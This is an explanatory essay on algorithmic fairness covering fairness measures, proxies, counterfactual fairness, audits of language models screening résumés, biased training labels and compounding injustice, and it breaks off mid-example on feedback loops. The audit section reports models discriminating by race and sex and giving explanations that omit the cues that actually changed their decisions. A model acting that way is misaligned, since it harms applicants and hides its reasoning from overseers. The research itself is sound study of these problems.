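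Heidari and colleagues show what each measure assumes about desert when we interpret it as a form of equal opportunity. Equalized odds assumes that everyone with the same outcome is equally deserving, even if becoming reliable was harder for some of them. Demographic parity assumes that everyone is equally deserving. This assumption is hard to believe about loans, but easier in an example from Hertweck and colleagues. After a flood, an algorithm sends rescue drones where they will save the most lives. One group lives mostly in the crowded city and the other mostly in the suburbs, and people in the city are ten times as likely to be rescued. Hertweck and colleagues think that fairness calls for more equal chances here, even if nobody has suffered past injustice, although it has to be weighed against the number of lives saved.

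### Is the conflict real?

Binns argues that individual and group fairness are not rival principles. He thinks each can express either belief about why groups differ.

| Why the groups differ | Individual fairness | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Compare people by their raw records | Calibration within groups |
| Unjust structures | Adjust the records for group disadvantage | Demographic parity |

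A college may believe that injustice explains a 100-point gap in average SAT scores between advantaged and disadvantaged applicants. It can then require equal admission rates for the two groups, or it can keep individual fairness and treat a disadvantaged applicant with 1,500 points as similar to an advantaged one with 1,600. Under either method, some applicants will complain that they lost their place to someone with a lower score. Because the complaint is the same, Binns says that these applicants really disagree with the college's belief about the gap.

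He also rejects the idea that individual fairness is special because it treats people as individuals. An individually fair model still gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded features. To judge people truly as individuals, someone would have to consider facts about each case that nobody had thought to record.

Binns is right that the usual contrast between the two is misleading, because it sets unadjusted records against demographic parity and so assumes a disagreement about the facts. But the methods in each row of his table can still lead to different decisions. Suppose our lender blames injustice for the 20-point gap in base rates and takes 20 points off every score in group A. The group's high scorers now have 40% and its low scorers 0%. If the lender refuses anyone above one in three, it makes the same decisions as before, and the refusal rates are still 75% and 25%.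 If it takes off 27 points instead, it lends to everyone in group A, and with only two scores, no flat adjustment gives equal shares.

Dwork and colleagues propose a closer combination called fair affirmative action. It requires equal shares, keeps individual fairness within each group, and relaxes it between groups. Our lender does this if it refuses 500 in each group by lottery, as long as we count high and low scorers as 1 apart. Every high scorer then has a two-thirds chance of refusal in group A and is certain to be refused in group B. The lender can no longer pick group A's worst applicants on purpose, which is an advantage over demographic parity alone, even for people who agree about the cause of the gap.

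Knowing the cause of a gap also isn't enough to choose a measure. Hertweck and colleagues imagine a serious disorder that develops before birth and would be equally common in two groups if not for pollution. Because of discrimination, mothers in one group more often live near factories, so more of their babies have the disorder. A treatment during pregnancy cures it but causes migraines, and a test identifies every case perfectly. The gap is due to unjust structures, which in Binns's table points towards demographic parity or adjusted records. But the treatment should go to the babies who have the disorder. Equalizing treatment rates or adjusting the test results would leave some of them untreated or cause migraines by treating healthy ones.

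Binns's answer to the disappointed applicant is also incomplete. For example, the lender now refuses an applicant in group B with a 20% risk. If group A's records are wrong, the lender can tell her that the person who got the loan was as good a risk as she was. But if the records are right and the cause is injustice, she can accept all of Binns's assumptions and still ask why she should lose a loan because of an injustice she didn't commit. Binns acknowledges that how far a decision-maker should correct for injustice is a further and more contentious question.

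Equal shares, adjusted scores and fair affirmative action all require the lender to consider each applicant's group, but many people think a fair lender should never know it.

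## Is a model that never sees race or sex free of discrimination?

Many people believe a lender can make its model fair by removing race, sex and other protected attributes from the model's training data. Legal scholars call this rule anti-classification. Two applicants who differ only in race then always get the same score, and a loan officer who doesn't know an applicant's race can't hold it against them.

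Following the rule against using race or sex does not prove that a model is free of discrimination. Until the 1960s, officials in the United States used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting, and Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that these tests did not mention race. COMPAS does not use race either, so ProPublica and Northpointe were arguing about a model that already followed the rule.

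### Recovering the missing label

In the redlining example, three-quarters of group A and one-quarter of group B live in Eastside, so an Eastside applicant has a 75% chance of belonging to group A. Suppose the records also show each applicant's brand of phone and usual supermarket, that each divides the groups in the same proportions, and that the three traits are unrelated within each group. An applicant with the address and phone typical of group A then has a 90% chance of belonging to it. If the supermarket is also typical of group A, the chance is 96%.

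A learning algorithm doesn't have to make this guess explicitly. If people in group A default more often, a combination of traits that tracks group membership will help the algorithm predict default. The lender may then refuse mostly the same people as it would have if it had used group membership itself.

An applicant's college can reveal race in the same way. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models screen job applicants. They added a line to anonymous résumés saying that the applicant belonged to a college's alumni network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white and in the same two cities. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. These colleges differ in more than race, but the gap shrank when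 the researchers suppressed the models' internal representation of race, which suggests that the models had inferred race from the college.

### A score that ignores sex

Hiding race or sex from a model can also harm the people it is supposed to protect. In many American jurisdictions, women reoffend less often than men of the same age with similar criminal histories and drug use, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that, across the whole range of COMPAS scores, women reoffended about as often as men who scored two points lower. ProPublica had also noticed the difference, estimating that 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men.

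Suppose a court has 300 male and 100 female defendants with identical records, and 60% of the men and 40% of the women would reoffend. A score that ignores sex gives all 400 a 55% risk of reoffending. If the court detains everyone above 50%, it detains them all, including 60 women who would not reoffend. A score that takes sex into account gives the women a 40% risk, so the court releases them.

Using sex can also prevent the same amount of crime with fewer people in jail. If the court ignored sex and detained 240 of these people at random, it would hold about 132 who would reoffend. It could hold the same number of reoffenders by detaining 220 of the men. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women, and its supreme court approved this in 2016 because accuracy benefits defendants as well as the courts.

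The men in this example can object that their scores rise from 55% to 60% because of their sex, and 120 of them would not reoffend. Corbett-Davies and Goel can answer that 60% is the better estimate, and that a court using the blind score will detain some women while releasing men who are more dangerous. But the same argument would support using race wherever it improved predictions, and many people who accept the use of sex would reject that. One reason to treat the two differently is that arrest records may exaggerate how often some racial groups offend. A score that uses race might then predict arrests better but crime worse.

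Many people also want developers to train models on data from every group and to delete the group labels, but these demands are in tension. If sex made no difference to the prediction, a model trained on data from enough men would work just as well for women. Data on women are often most valuable when the same record predicts something different for a woman than for a man, and then the model needs the sex label.

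### What makes a trait a proxy?

A lender that still wants to be blind to race and sex might delete proxies as well as protected attributes. But nearly every trait in a predictive model is at least slightly correlated with race or sex, including some that most people consider legitimate, such as education in hiring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes four accounts of what makes a trait a proxy. They differ on whether a lender that uses postcodes is using a proxy, and on whether a hiring algorithm is doing so when it marks down graduates of certain women's colleges because earlier graduates did badly as software engineers.

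| A trait is a proxy if | Postcode in lending | Women's colleges in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| it correlates closely with the protected attribute | Yes, if housing is segregated enough | Unclear |
| it predicts the outcome only because of that correlation | Usually no | Probably yes |
| past injustice produced the correlation | Yes | Arguably yes |
| the user means it to select by the protected attribute | Only if the lender does | Only if the employer does |

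The correlation account needs a cutoff, and it isn't obvious where to put it. In our example, the postcode identifies an applicant's group 75% of the time. The colleges raise a further problem, because nearly all their graduates are women but most women went somewhere else. The employer can therefore infer an applicant's sex if she attended one of these colleges, but learns very little about it if the applicant didn't.

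On another account, whether a trait is a proxy depends on why it helps predict the outcome. In our redlining example, 60% of Eastside applicants and 20% of Westside applicants default, whichever group they belong to. Address therefore predicts default even within each group, so on this account it is not a proxy. Suppose instead that everyone in group A had a 50% chance of default and everyone in group B a 30% chance, wherever they lived. A model without group labels would still use addresses, because 45% of Eastside applicants would default, compared with 35% of Westside applicants. Address would then be a proxy, because it would be useful only as a sign of the applicant's group.

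The hiring algorithm probably fails this test, unless the colleges teach computer science badly. If an employer may not use sex even when it predicts performance, it would be odd to let the employer use a trait that predicts performance only because it reveals sex. But real postcodes also reflect wealth and income, so they pass the test, and many people feel that an account that doesn't count their use as discrimination is incomplete.

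The injustice account explains that feeling. Postcodes reveal race in the United States largely because of housing discrimination and segregation. Attending a women's college is arguably a proxy for sex on this account too, since many of these colleges opened when leading universities did not admit women. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues that a proxy need not even correlate with the protected attribute. The difficulty with the injustice account is that past injustice has also affected incomes, schooling and credit histories, so almost everything a lender wants to know could count as a proxy for race.

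Under the much narrower intention account, postcodes are a proxy for race if a lender chooses them to exclude Black applicants, but not if it chooses them to predict default. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 1979, when it declined to treat a hiring preference for veterans as a proxy for sex. Algorithms have no such intentions, and an employer may not know that its algorithm has learned to mark down applicants from women's colleges. An employer that finds out and keeps using the algorithm is a harder case, because it may accept the effect without wanting it. People who hold this view also disagree about cases where the intention is good, such as a college favouring poor neighbourhoods to admit more Black students.

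These accounts are partly about different things. Intention matters most when we blame someone, while the usefulness account gives a lender something to check in its data. Corbett-Davies and Goel avoid the dispute by arguing that decision-makers should sometimes use the protected attribute itself. If they are right, it hardly matters whether another trait is a proxy for that attribute.

### Would the result have been the same?

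Lists of suspicious traits leave out how a person came to have those traits. Causal approaches begin with a diagram of what affects what. Under counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, a decision is fair if the person would have received the same result had they belonged to another group.

Here is a simple diagram for a lender that looks only at income:

Group → income → decision

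Personal circumstances → income

Suppose incomes average $40,000 in group B and $30,000 in group A, and that belonging to group A causes the difference. A lender refuses anyone earning less than $38,000, so it refuses Dana, who is in group A and earns $35,000. She earns $5,000 more than her group's average, which we attribute to her personal circumstances. To work out what she would have earned in group B, we add that $5,000 to group B's average and get $45,000. She would have got the loan, so the decision is not counterfactually fair, even though the lender never knew her group.

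The lender could comply by comparing each applicant's income with their group's average. Dana would then count as equal to someone in group B who earns $45,000. This resembles Roemer's idea of comparing people by their rank within their own group, and it requires the lender to know each applicant's group. If the lender uses income in this example, it can be blind or counterfactually fair, but not both.

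If repayment depends on how much money people have, Dana is a worse risk than a borrower with $45,000, and the lender now has to ignore that. In a 2023 version of their paper, written with three other researchers, Corbett-Davies and Goel criticise all rules that limit the effect of race or sex on decisions, arguing that they typically lead to policies that are worse than some available alternative by every standard the decision-maker cares about.

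One response is to forbid only some of the paths in the diagram. *Evidence Without Injustice* gives the example of a biological marker that is more common in one racial group for genetic reasons and that helps to predict an illness. A doctor who uses the marker lets race affect the prediction, but few would object. A prediction based on a postcode is different if segregation makes where people live depend on their race. Somebody still has to decide which paths are acceptable, which is much the same problem as deciding which traits are proxies.

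### Can we change a person's race and nothing else?

Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann object to the diagram itself, arguing that race and sex partly consist of the traits that such diagrams treat as their effects. Suppose a hiring algorithm with no information about sex learns that mathematics graduates make good programmers. Society steers men towards mathematics and women away from it. If being likely to study mathematics is part of being a man, then the algorithm is already responding to sex when it favours mathematics graduates.

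Similarly, some philosophers hold that being Black in America consists partly in facing social subordination, such as heavier policing. Dana's low income might then be part of her race rather than an effect of it. On this view, deleting a column marked "race" doesn't make a model blind to race. It also makes little sense to ask what would happen to Dana if we changed her race and nothing else.

The philosopher Naftali Weinberger replies that we can still study discrimination as a matter of cause and effect if we look at signals of race and sex. A researcher can't change an applicant's race, for example, but can change the name on a résumé and see whether an employer reacts. This answer works well when someone reacts to a name or a face, but it doesn't help with Dana's lender, which knows only her income.

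But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument does not settle Dana's case either. If income is part of race, every lender that considers income is in some sense considering race, and we still have to decide when that is wrong. Most of us would think a lender should be allowed to ask whether an applicant can afford the repayments. If income is not part of race, we can still think it unfair to refuse loans to people whom discrimination has made poor.

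### Would the evidence work in a just society?

*Evidence Without Injustice* proposes testing whether a piece of evidence would still help predict the outcome if the relevant injustices had never occurred. This test doesn't require us to imagine anyone changing race. To apply it, we work out why the evidence is predictive, check whether unjust practices are part of the explanation, and then imagine the world without those practices.

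The main example compares two ways to decide where to send police. One uses past crime records to predict where crimes will happen. The other uses cameras spread evenly across the city to locate newly reported crimes. Both send more officers to minority neighbourhoods. But the past records are useful largely because segregation and underinvestment have concentrated crime in certain places, whereas the cameras would work equally well in a just society. Past records can also pass the test. For example, records of pickpocketing at a busy station would be useful even in a just society, because crowds would still attract pickpockets.

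An Eastside address would probably fail this test, because without segregation and unequal access to wealth we would not expect postcodes to predict repayment well. Low income would presumably pass, because even if fewer people in group A were poor in a just society, poor people would still find it harder to repay. The test therefore gives the lender a reason to stop using addresses but does not help Dana. It would also cast doubt on marking down women's colleges if sexism made their graduates less successful.

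Failing the test is a reason to be cautious about using evidence to punish people or deny them things, but it doesn't rule this out. It can even be a reason to use the evidence to help them. For example, unstable housing may predict that a drug will work badly because patients have trouble storing it and attending appointments. A hospital should not refuse them the drug for that reason, but it could use the same information to offer them transport or help with housing.

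It can be hard to know how a society without past injustice would work, but *Evidence Without Injustice* argues that we only need reasonable confidence, and that we can be fairly sure eyewitnesses would still be useful. We can be less sure about criminal records, which might predict future crime partly because of unequal policing and partly because of lasting differences between people. It is also unclear why women reoffend less than men, so it is unclear whether a court's use of sex would pass the test.

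### Language models that read résumés

The argument about blindness has reappeared with language models, which can read an entire résumé, including the applicant's name. Researchers usually audit these models with a method from studies of human employers. They compare the results for applications that are identical except for the name, which can signal race or sex.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models in this way on about 6,000 real job postings. Each model decided whether to offer a telephone interview to each candidate in 24,024 pairs, one with a distinctively white name and the other with a distinctively Black name. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, selected white candidates 2.12 percentage points more often. A field experiment that sent more than 83,000 applications to large American employers had found almost the same gap, 2.1 points. None of the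 13 newer models, the latest from April 2026, significantly favoured white candidates, and nine significantly favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.01 points.

The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 newer models in that test favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues consider a gap in either direction unfair. They suggest that companies' efforts to make models behave better may have first reversed the bias and then reduced it, since GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap by race or sex. The test included only one model from 2023, so it is weak evidence of a general trend, but it shows that we can't learn much about one model from an audit of another.

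The results of an audit with one prompt may not hold for another prompt either. Karvonen and Marks told models not to discriminate, and in simple tests this nearly eliminated the gaps. When they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black candidates and women. Removing the company's statements about diversity made little difference. The researchers found no mention of race or sex in the models' explanations of their decisions, even for 63 résumés on which one model had changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed.

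Karvonen and Marks then tried to make the models blind to race and sex by changing their internal activity. They found the patterns in each model that distinguished Black from white candidates and women from men, and shifted these patterns to a midpoint. The gaps usually fell below one point and never exceeded 2.5. The method also worked when a candidate's college was the only clue to race, where deleting names would not have helped. The models' scores on a general test of knowledge fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

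The results also depend on what the model has to decide. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men. Differences by race were less consistent. A DeepSeek model had favoured women by 2.12 points in Gao and colleagues' test of interviews, but here a DeepSeek model estimated higher salaries for men.

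The male and female versions in this audit differed in wording as well as in name, title and pronouns. Keita and colleagues described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic", because people often describe applicants this way. On 300 résumés, they measured the effects of the two kinds of cue separately. The wording affected salaries in every case they tested, while the name, title and pronouns had a clear effect in only four of eight. Where both mattered, the name, title and pronouns explained between about a third and three-fifths of the gap. Anyone who thinks that describing oneself in a feminine way is part of being a woman will count the whole gap as sex discrimination. Others will count only the part due to the name, title and pronouns, and will treat the wording as a possible proxy for sex.

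Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, instead used a causal diagram to separate acceptable effects from unacceptable ones. They generated about 60,900 résumés for five occupations from American population statistics, so that education, experience, names and home states varied with race and sex roughly as they do in reality. Their diagram has three paths from race or sex to a model's score:

Race or sex → education and experience → score

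Race or sex → name and home state → score

Race or sex → score

Yu and colleagues treat the path through education and experience as potentially justified and the path through name and home state as a modern form of redlining. Any effect of race or sex on the score that takes neither path is a direct effect. In 80 of their 120 tests, the résumés had no photograph and did not state race or sex, yet they still found a direct effect in 49 of those 80. In six of the 120 tests, a direct effect and an indirect one nearly cancelled out, so an auditor who compared only average scores would have seen no problem.

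A model that reads a résumé can learn the candidate's sex only from what is on the page, so the direct effect must actually travel through the name or some other detail that the statistical analysis did not fully capture. Treating education as part of the acceptable path is also a choice. Yu and colleagues say the traits could be sorted in other ways, and anyone who thinks unequal schooling is the main injustice would sort them differently.

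### When a model should notice the difference

In most of these audits, a fair model is one that gives the same answer whatever a person's race or sex. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that this standard is often mistaken. For example, Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis, and Anthropic's Claude said that military fitness requirements were the same for men and women. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 earlier sets of test questions about fairness and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring differences between groups.

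They wrote eight new sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. In half of the questions, the right answer distinguishes between groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. Four sets are about facts, such as whether a synagogue hiring a director may limit its search to Reform Jews. The other four are about values, with questions such as who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party, or whether there should be more effort to recruit Black management analysts.

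Wang and colleagues give each model two scores. Difference awareness is how often the model picks the right group when a question calls for a distinction. Contextual awareness measures whether the model draws distinctions only where it should. Suppose a model picks the right group in 600 of 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, and wrongly singles out a group in 200 of 1,000 questions that don't. Its difference awareness is 600/1,000, or 0.6, and its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 200), or 0.75. A model that always treated groups alike would score zero for difference awareness, and random guessing would score a third on both measures.

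Of the ten models tested, the two that did best on older fairness tests scored at least 0.95 on them but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Instructions to avoid bias, which had worked in simple résumé tests, usually made difference awareness worse. For example, a model might correctly answer that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but answer that they weren't when told to be fair.

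That is an error, but a low score on the questions about values is harder to interpret. A model that opposes special efforts to recruit Black analysts is marked wrong, although many people would give the same answer. Wang and colleagues accept that users may hold other values and advise against averaging the eight results into a single score.

In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspect that models can often recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is the easier answer. They asked ten models to decide first whether a situation called for equal or different treatment, then to answer the question. On the four question sets about values, this produced the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. Difference awareness is measured only on questions that call for a distinction, so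 a prompt could also raise it by making a model distinguish between groups more often even when the question doesn't call for it. When the researchers supplied the right answer to the first step, the models' final answers did not always improve, and some got worse.

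## What if the data record an unjust world, or record it badly?

Whether or not a model takes race into account, it learns from records of what happened to people in the past. Those records can be wrong, or they can accurately show differences that exist only because of past injustice. Better data will correct the errors, but will only measure the differences caused by injustice more accurately.

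### Cost instead of illness

American health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex health needs and offer them extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one that affected millions of patients. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score, judging by signs of uncontrolled illness. Removing this disparity would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

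The trouble arose because health systems wanted to find the sickest patients, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Black patients have less access to care, and less money is spent on treating them, so cost is a poor substitute for sickness, though it may have looked reasonable because sick people usually cost more. Suppose two patients each have four chronic conditions. One costs $8,000 a year, and the other, who has trouble seeing a doctor, costs $5,000. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will still rank the second patient as less in need.

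The manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined a patient's predicted costs with their predicted number of active chronic conditions. This reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, although Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* puts the reduction at 84%. Most of the bias therefore came from one decision about what to predict. The researchers could detect the bias because they had other evidence of how sick the patients were, and such evidence is often missing elsewhere.

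### Arrests instead of crimes

Courts have no complete record of who commits crimes, so the developers of risk tools usually rely on arrests. In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) gives reasons why arrests are a poor substitute. Many crimes go undetected, some places have more intensive policing than others, and police are more likely to arrest members of some groups even when all groups offend at the same rate.

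Suppose 300 of every 1,000 people in each of two neighbourhoods commit a crime. Police catch half of the offenders in the first neighbourhood and a third in the second, so the arrest rates are 15% and 10%. A model that predicts arrests perfectly will rate people in the first neighbourhood as one and a half times as risky as people in the second. If the model also uses past arrests to make its predictions, heavier policing raises people's scores and then produces the new arrests that seem to confirm them.

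Both sides of the COMPAS dispute relied on records of new arrests, so neither side's figures measure how often COMPAS was wrong about crime itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a partial remedy, which is to count only arrests for violent crime, because people think those data are less biased. But violent crime is rarer, so developers have fewer cases to learn from.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

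Lenders have a different problem, which is that they can't see what the applicants they refused would have done. We have been assuming that our lender knows this. A real lender would see only that 50 of the 250 borrowers in group A default, and 150 of the 750 in group B, which is 20% in each group. From these data, nobody could tell that the base rates are 50% and 30%, or calculate a false positive rate.

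If the high scorers in group A were actually safe, the lender would not find out, because it lends to none of them. It could learn more by lending to a few high scorers chosen at random, but some of them would probably default.

Coston points out that the COMPAS data have the same gap. They cover only people who had a chance to reoffend, although courts are supposed to use the tool to assess everyone, including those they then detain. Researchers can estimate the missing outcomes from similar people whom judges released, but this works well only if the records include whatever led judges to release some people and detain others.

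### Too few examples

A model can also do badly for a group because its training data include too few members of that group. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. The programs did worse on women than on men, worse on darker skin than on lighter skin, and especially badly on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru traced this to training data with too few women and too few people with darker skin.

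The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that this gap has since narrowed, although similar ones occur elsewhere. The study also helped make outside audits of AI systems common, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Much of the argument about face recognition has moved from its accuracy to whether anyone should use it, because even an accurate system can help governments and companies watch people.

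A representative sample does not solve the problem. Suppose a lender's 1,000 past borrowers include 50 people from a small minority, which matches its 5% share of the population. If 15 of them defaulted, the lender would estimate the group's default rate at 30%, but with so few people the estimate could easily be off by 13 percentage points. An estimate for the other 950 borrowers would usually be within three points. To be equally sure about both groups, the lender would need far more than 5% of its records to come from the minority.

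Even data with equal numbers of people from each group may represent some groups badly. Some researchers traced part of software's difficulty in recognising women's faces to training on photographs of celebrities. Famous women tend to wear more makeup than other women, so the software learned to treat makeup as a sign of being female, and adding more famous women to the data would not have helped.

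### Passing a test with the wrong answers

Biased outcome data also distort the statistics people use to check for unfairness. Suppose that 100 of the 500 recorded defaults in group A are mistakes because the lender, like the bank clerks in Binns's example, gave group A less time to repay. If a fifth of the recorded defaults are wrong at each score, 90 of the mistakes are among the high scorers and 10 among the low scorers. We again assume that we know what the refused applicants would have done.

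| | Group A, as recorded | Group A, corrected | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Refusal rate | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| High scorers who would default | 60% | 48% | 60% |
| Low scorers who would default | 20% | 16% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 60% | 65% | 14% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 10% | 50% |

The lender's scores are perfectly calibrated against its records, but a score of 60% overstates the risk of high scorers in group A, only 48% of whom would default. The false positive rate is also higher than it appears in the records. The false negative rate stays the same only because mistakes in the records are equally common among people with high and low scores.

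Equalising the error rates does not solve this problem, because the lender has to use the same records. The lotteries described earlier brought the recorded false positive rate to 45% in both groups. With the corrected figures, the rate is 49% in group A and still 45% in group B, so the lender would wrongly believe that it had achieved equalized odds.

However, correcting the records may not change any decisions. If the lender breaks even at a one-in-three chance of default, it will still refuse people with a 48% chance. If it breaks even at 50%, it should now lend to all 750 high scorers in group A, while still refusing those in group B.

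### Testing what a model predicts

Coston proposes a test for a related fault, where a model predicts something quite different from what its users want. A law school, for example, wants a model that predicts who will succeed there, not one that mainly identifies white applicants. The test compares how well the model's scores predict several reasonable measures of success with how well they predict race. Past injustice may have linked race to success, so the scores can predict race to some extent and still pass.

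The test first recalibrates the scores separately for each outcome. Then, for each person, it ranks the outcomes from best predicted to worst. A model passes if race tends to rank below the measures of success by more than chance would explain.

Coston tried this on a model that used admissions test scores and college grades to predict whether law students' first-year grades would be above the median. She compared predictions of sex and race with predictions of first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for sex, which was the worst-predicted outcome for 46% of people and the best-predicted for only 2%. It failed for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91%. A version trained to conceal race also failed.

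The result for race is weaker evidence than it seems. Because 93% of people in these data are white, predicting that each person is very likely to be white gives a small error for nearly everyone. Predicting who will be above the median is much harder, because only half of people are. Even a score that carried no information about race could therefore fail the test.

Another of Coston's figures is better evidence that the model separated people by race much more accurately than by first-year grades, because it doesn't depend on how common each outcome is. In random pairs of one white and one non-white person, the white person had the higher score 89% of the time. In pairs with one person above the median grade and one below, the person with the better grades had the higher score only 63% of the time.

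The results for COMPAS were inconclusive. Coston could not show that its scores predicted rearrest better than they predicted whether a defendant was Black or was under 25, although the result for race only just missed the cutoff. She warns that a model can fail the test because the sample is too small. A model can also pass by predicting rearrest, even if rearrest is a poor measure of crime. When a model keeps failing, she recommends reconsidering what it is supposed to predict before trying to adjust the model.

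### When the records are right

Now suppose the lender's records are accurate, and half of group A really would default. The law professor Sandra Mayson argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* that the deepest problem with risk assessment is prediction itself. All prediction uses the past to guess the future, so in a racially unequal society any method of prediction will carry the inequality forward. She thinks that removing factors correlated with race or equalising the predictions would be superficial at best. So would abandoning algorithms, because a judge who goes by instinct is also making predictions from the past.

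In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) explains why this might wrong the people affected, even when the predictions are accurate. One of her examples is Darnell, whose salary is low because employers discriminated against him. A lender that refuses him a home loan because of his salary worsens the effects of discrimination it did not cause, since he now has no house as well as a badly paid job.

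Hellman calls this compounding an injustice. A decision-maker compounds an injustice by treating it, or its immediate effects, as a reason for a decision that adds to the harm. In another of her examples, a life insurer charges an abused woman more because victims of domestic abuse are more likely to die. The higher price may accurately reflect her risk, but it adds a financial cost to the abuse.

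More data may not help Darnell. The lender could look at his credit history, health and marital status instead of his salary, but discrimination may have affected all three. Hellman thinks machine learning could find predictors less affected by injustice, but only if someone designs it to look for them.

Hellman presents this as one reason against a decision, and other reasons can outweigh it. A lender needs borrowers who repay, so her principle may help only applicants who fall just short of qualifying. The lender needs good grounds for thinking that injustice caused an applicant's low income, but not proof. She leaves open whether we should also avoid compounding misfortunes that are nobody's fault.

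Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that such a duty exists. In an example he gave at the Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness in 2020, society pressures women into taking longer parental leave than men, and employers then prefer men because they take less leave. He accepts that many cases like this are wrong, but suggests that they may violate a different duty, the duty not to make people who are unjustly badly off even worse off. The two duties usually forbid the same actions. But if the insurer charged the abused woman more because she went skydiving, it would violate only the duty Lippert-Rasmussen suggests.

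### The pattern matters more than the history

In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, Eidelson (2021) agrees that accurate decisions can be objectionable but gives a different reason. He thinks inequality is especially harmful when it follows lines such as race or sex. If employers expect less of Black applicants, some Black people will reasonably invest less in skills that employers may not reward, and the expectation becomes more accurate. Segregation concentrates disadvantage among people who might otherwise have helped one another, and stigma makes everyone else less sympathetic.

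On this view, a lender should worry about how its decisions will affect the pattern, whatever caused it. This concern could apply even if the lender knew exactly who would repay. Relying on predictions usually makes the problem worse, because group A's good borrowers look less promising than group B's and so are refused loans more often. Eidelson's and Hellman's arguments therefore lead to different conclusions in several kinds of cases.

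| Case | Does it compound an injustice? | Does it sustain a harmful pattern? |
|---|---|---|
| A height rule keeps most women out of a mostly male job | No, because injustice didn't make women shorter | Yes |
| An employer uses a generalisation about Black applicants to reject a rich, recent African immigrant | Probably not, if she has suffered little racial injustice | Yes |
| A lender refuses a white applicant who is poor because her school was unjustly short of money | Yes | Not a racial one |
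| A racial gap in income arose without any injustice | No | Yes |

When our lender refused 500 people in each group, it made 250 extra loans in group A, and 150 of those borrowers defaulted. Eidelson would weigh the benefit of the other 100 loans against the harm from the defaults. If the defaults left group A worse off overall, he would favour the original, stricter rule, despite its unequal refusal rates. Hellman could also accept that rule, but if injustice explained the high scores of the 100 who would have repaid, she would still see a reason to lend to each of them.

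Eidelson is more convincing about what a lender's general policy should be, because a policy affects many people besides those it turns down. But under his argument, Darnell has no special complaint. It supports helping him because that would improve the pattern, and someone just as poor for other reasons might get no help. Hellman's argument is closer to what Darnell would probably say.

### Why should the lender pay?

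A lender might reply that it didn't discriminate against Darnell and has no duty to make up for what his employers did. Hellman accepts that the lender isn't responsible for the original injustice, but argues that it is responsible for how it responds, because it chose to use income and knows what that choice will do to people like Darnell.

Eidelson thinks this blames the lender for too much. Hellman allows that someone may open a shop near a competitor weakened by a robbery, as long as the robbery isn't the reason for opening there. Eidelson imagines a company that opens wherever there is unmet demand, including near the robbed shop. Staying away to let that shop recover would be charity, and other people probably need the money more. Similarly, a lender uses income because it helps predict repayment, and the lender would use it in a just society too. It is hard to see how this makes the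 lender a party to the discrimination.

This reply works better against Hellman's argument than against Eidelson's. His argument depends only on whether a lender makes future inequality worse, which it can do even if it had nothing to do with the past. It remains unclear why lenders should bear the cost instead of taxpayers. Hellman recognises that competition adds to the difficulty, because an insurer that spreads the cost of abuse victims' higher risk over all its customers may lose them to a cheaper rival. She suggests that a law binding every insurer may be necessary. The objection therefore has some force against asking one company to act alone, but much less against sharing the cost.

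### How a mistake can become true

A feedback loop occurs when a decision based on a prediction changes the data used for later predictions. In the undergraduate thesis *Compounding Injustice*, Laufer (2019) used court records from Philadelphia and found signs that incarceration itself makes later convictions more likely. Those convictions then raise people's future risk scores. The effect is hard to measure because judges tend to incarcerate people they already consider risky.

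Suppose a court has 1,000 defendants from Eastside and 1,000 from Westside, and that 40% of each group would be convicted again if released. Because police have made more arrests in Eastside, a model wrongly gives Eastside defendants a score of 46%, while Westside defendants correctly get 40%. The court jails everyone who scores above 45%. People who are jailed lose jobs and homes, and their chance of another conviction after release rises by ten percentage points.

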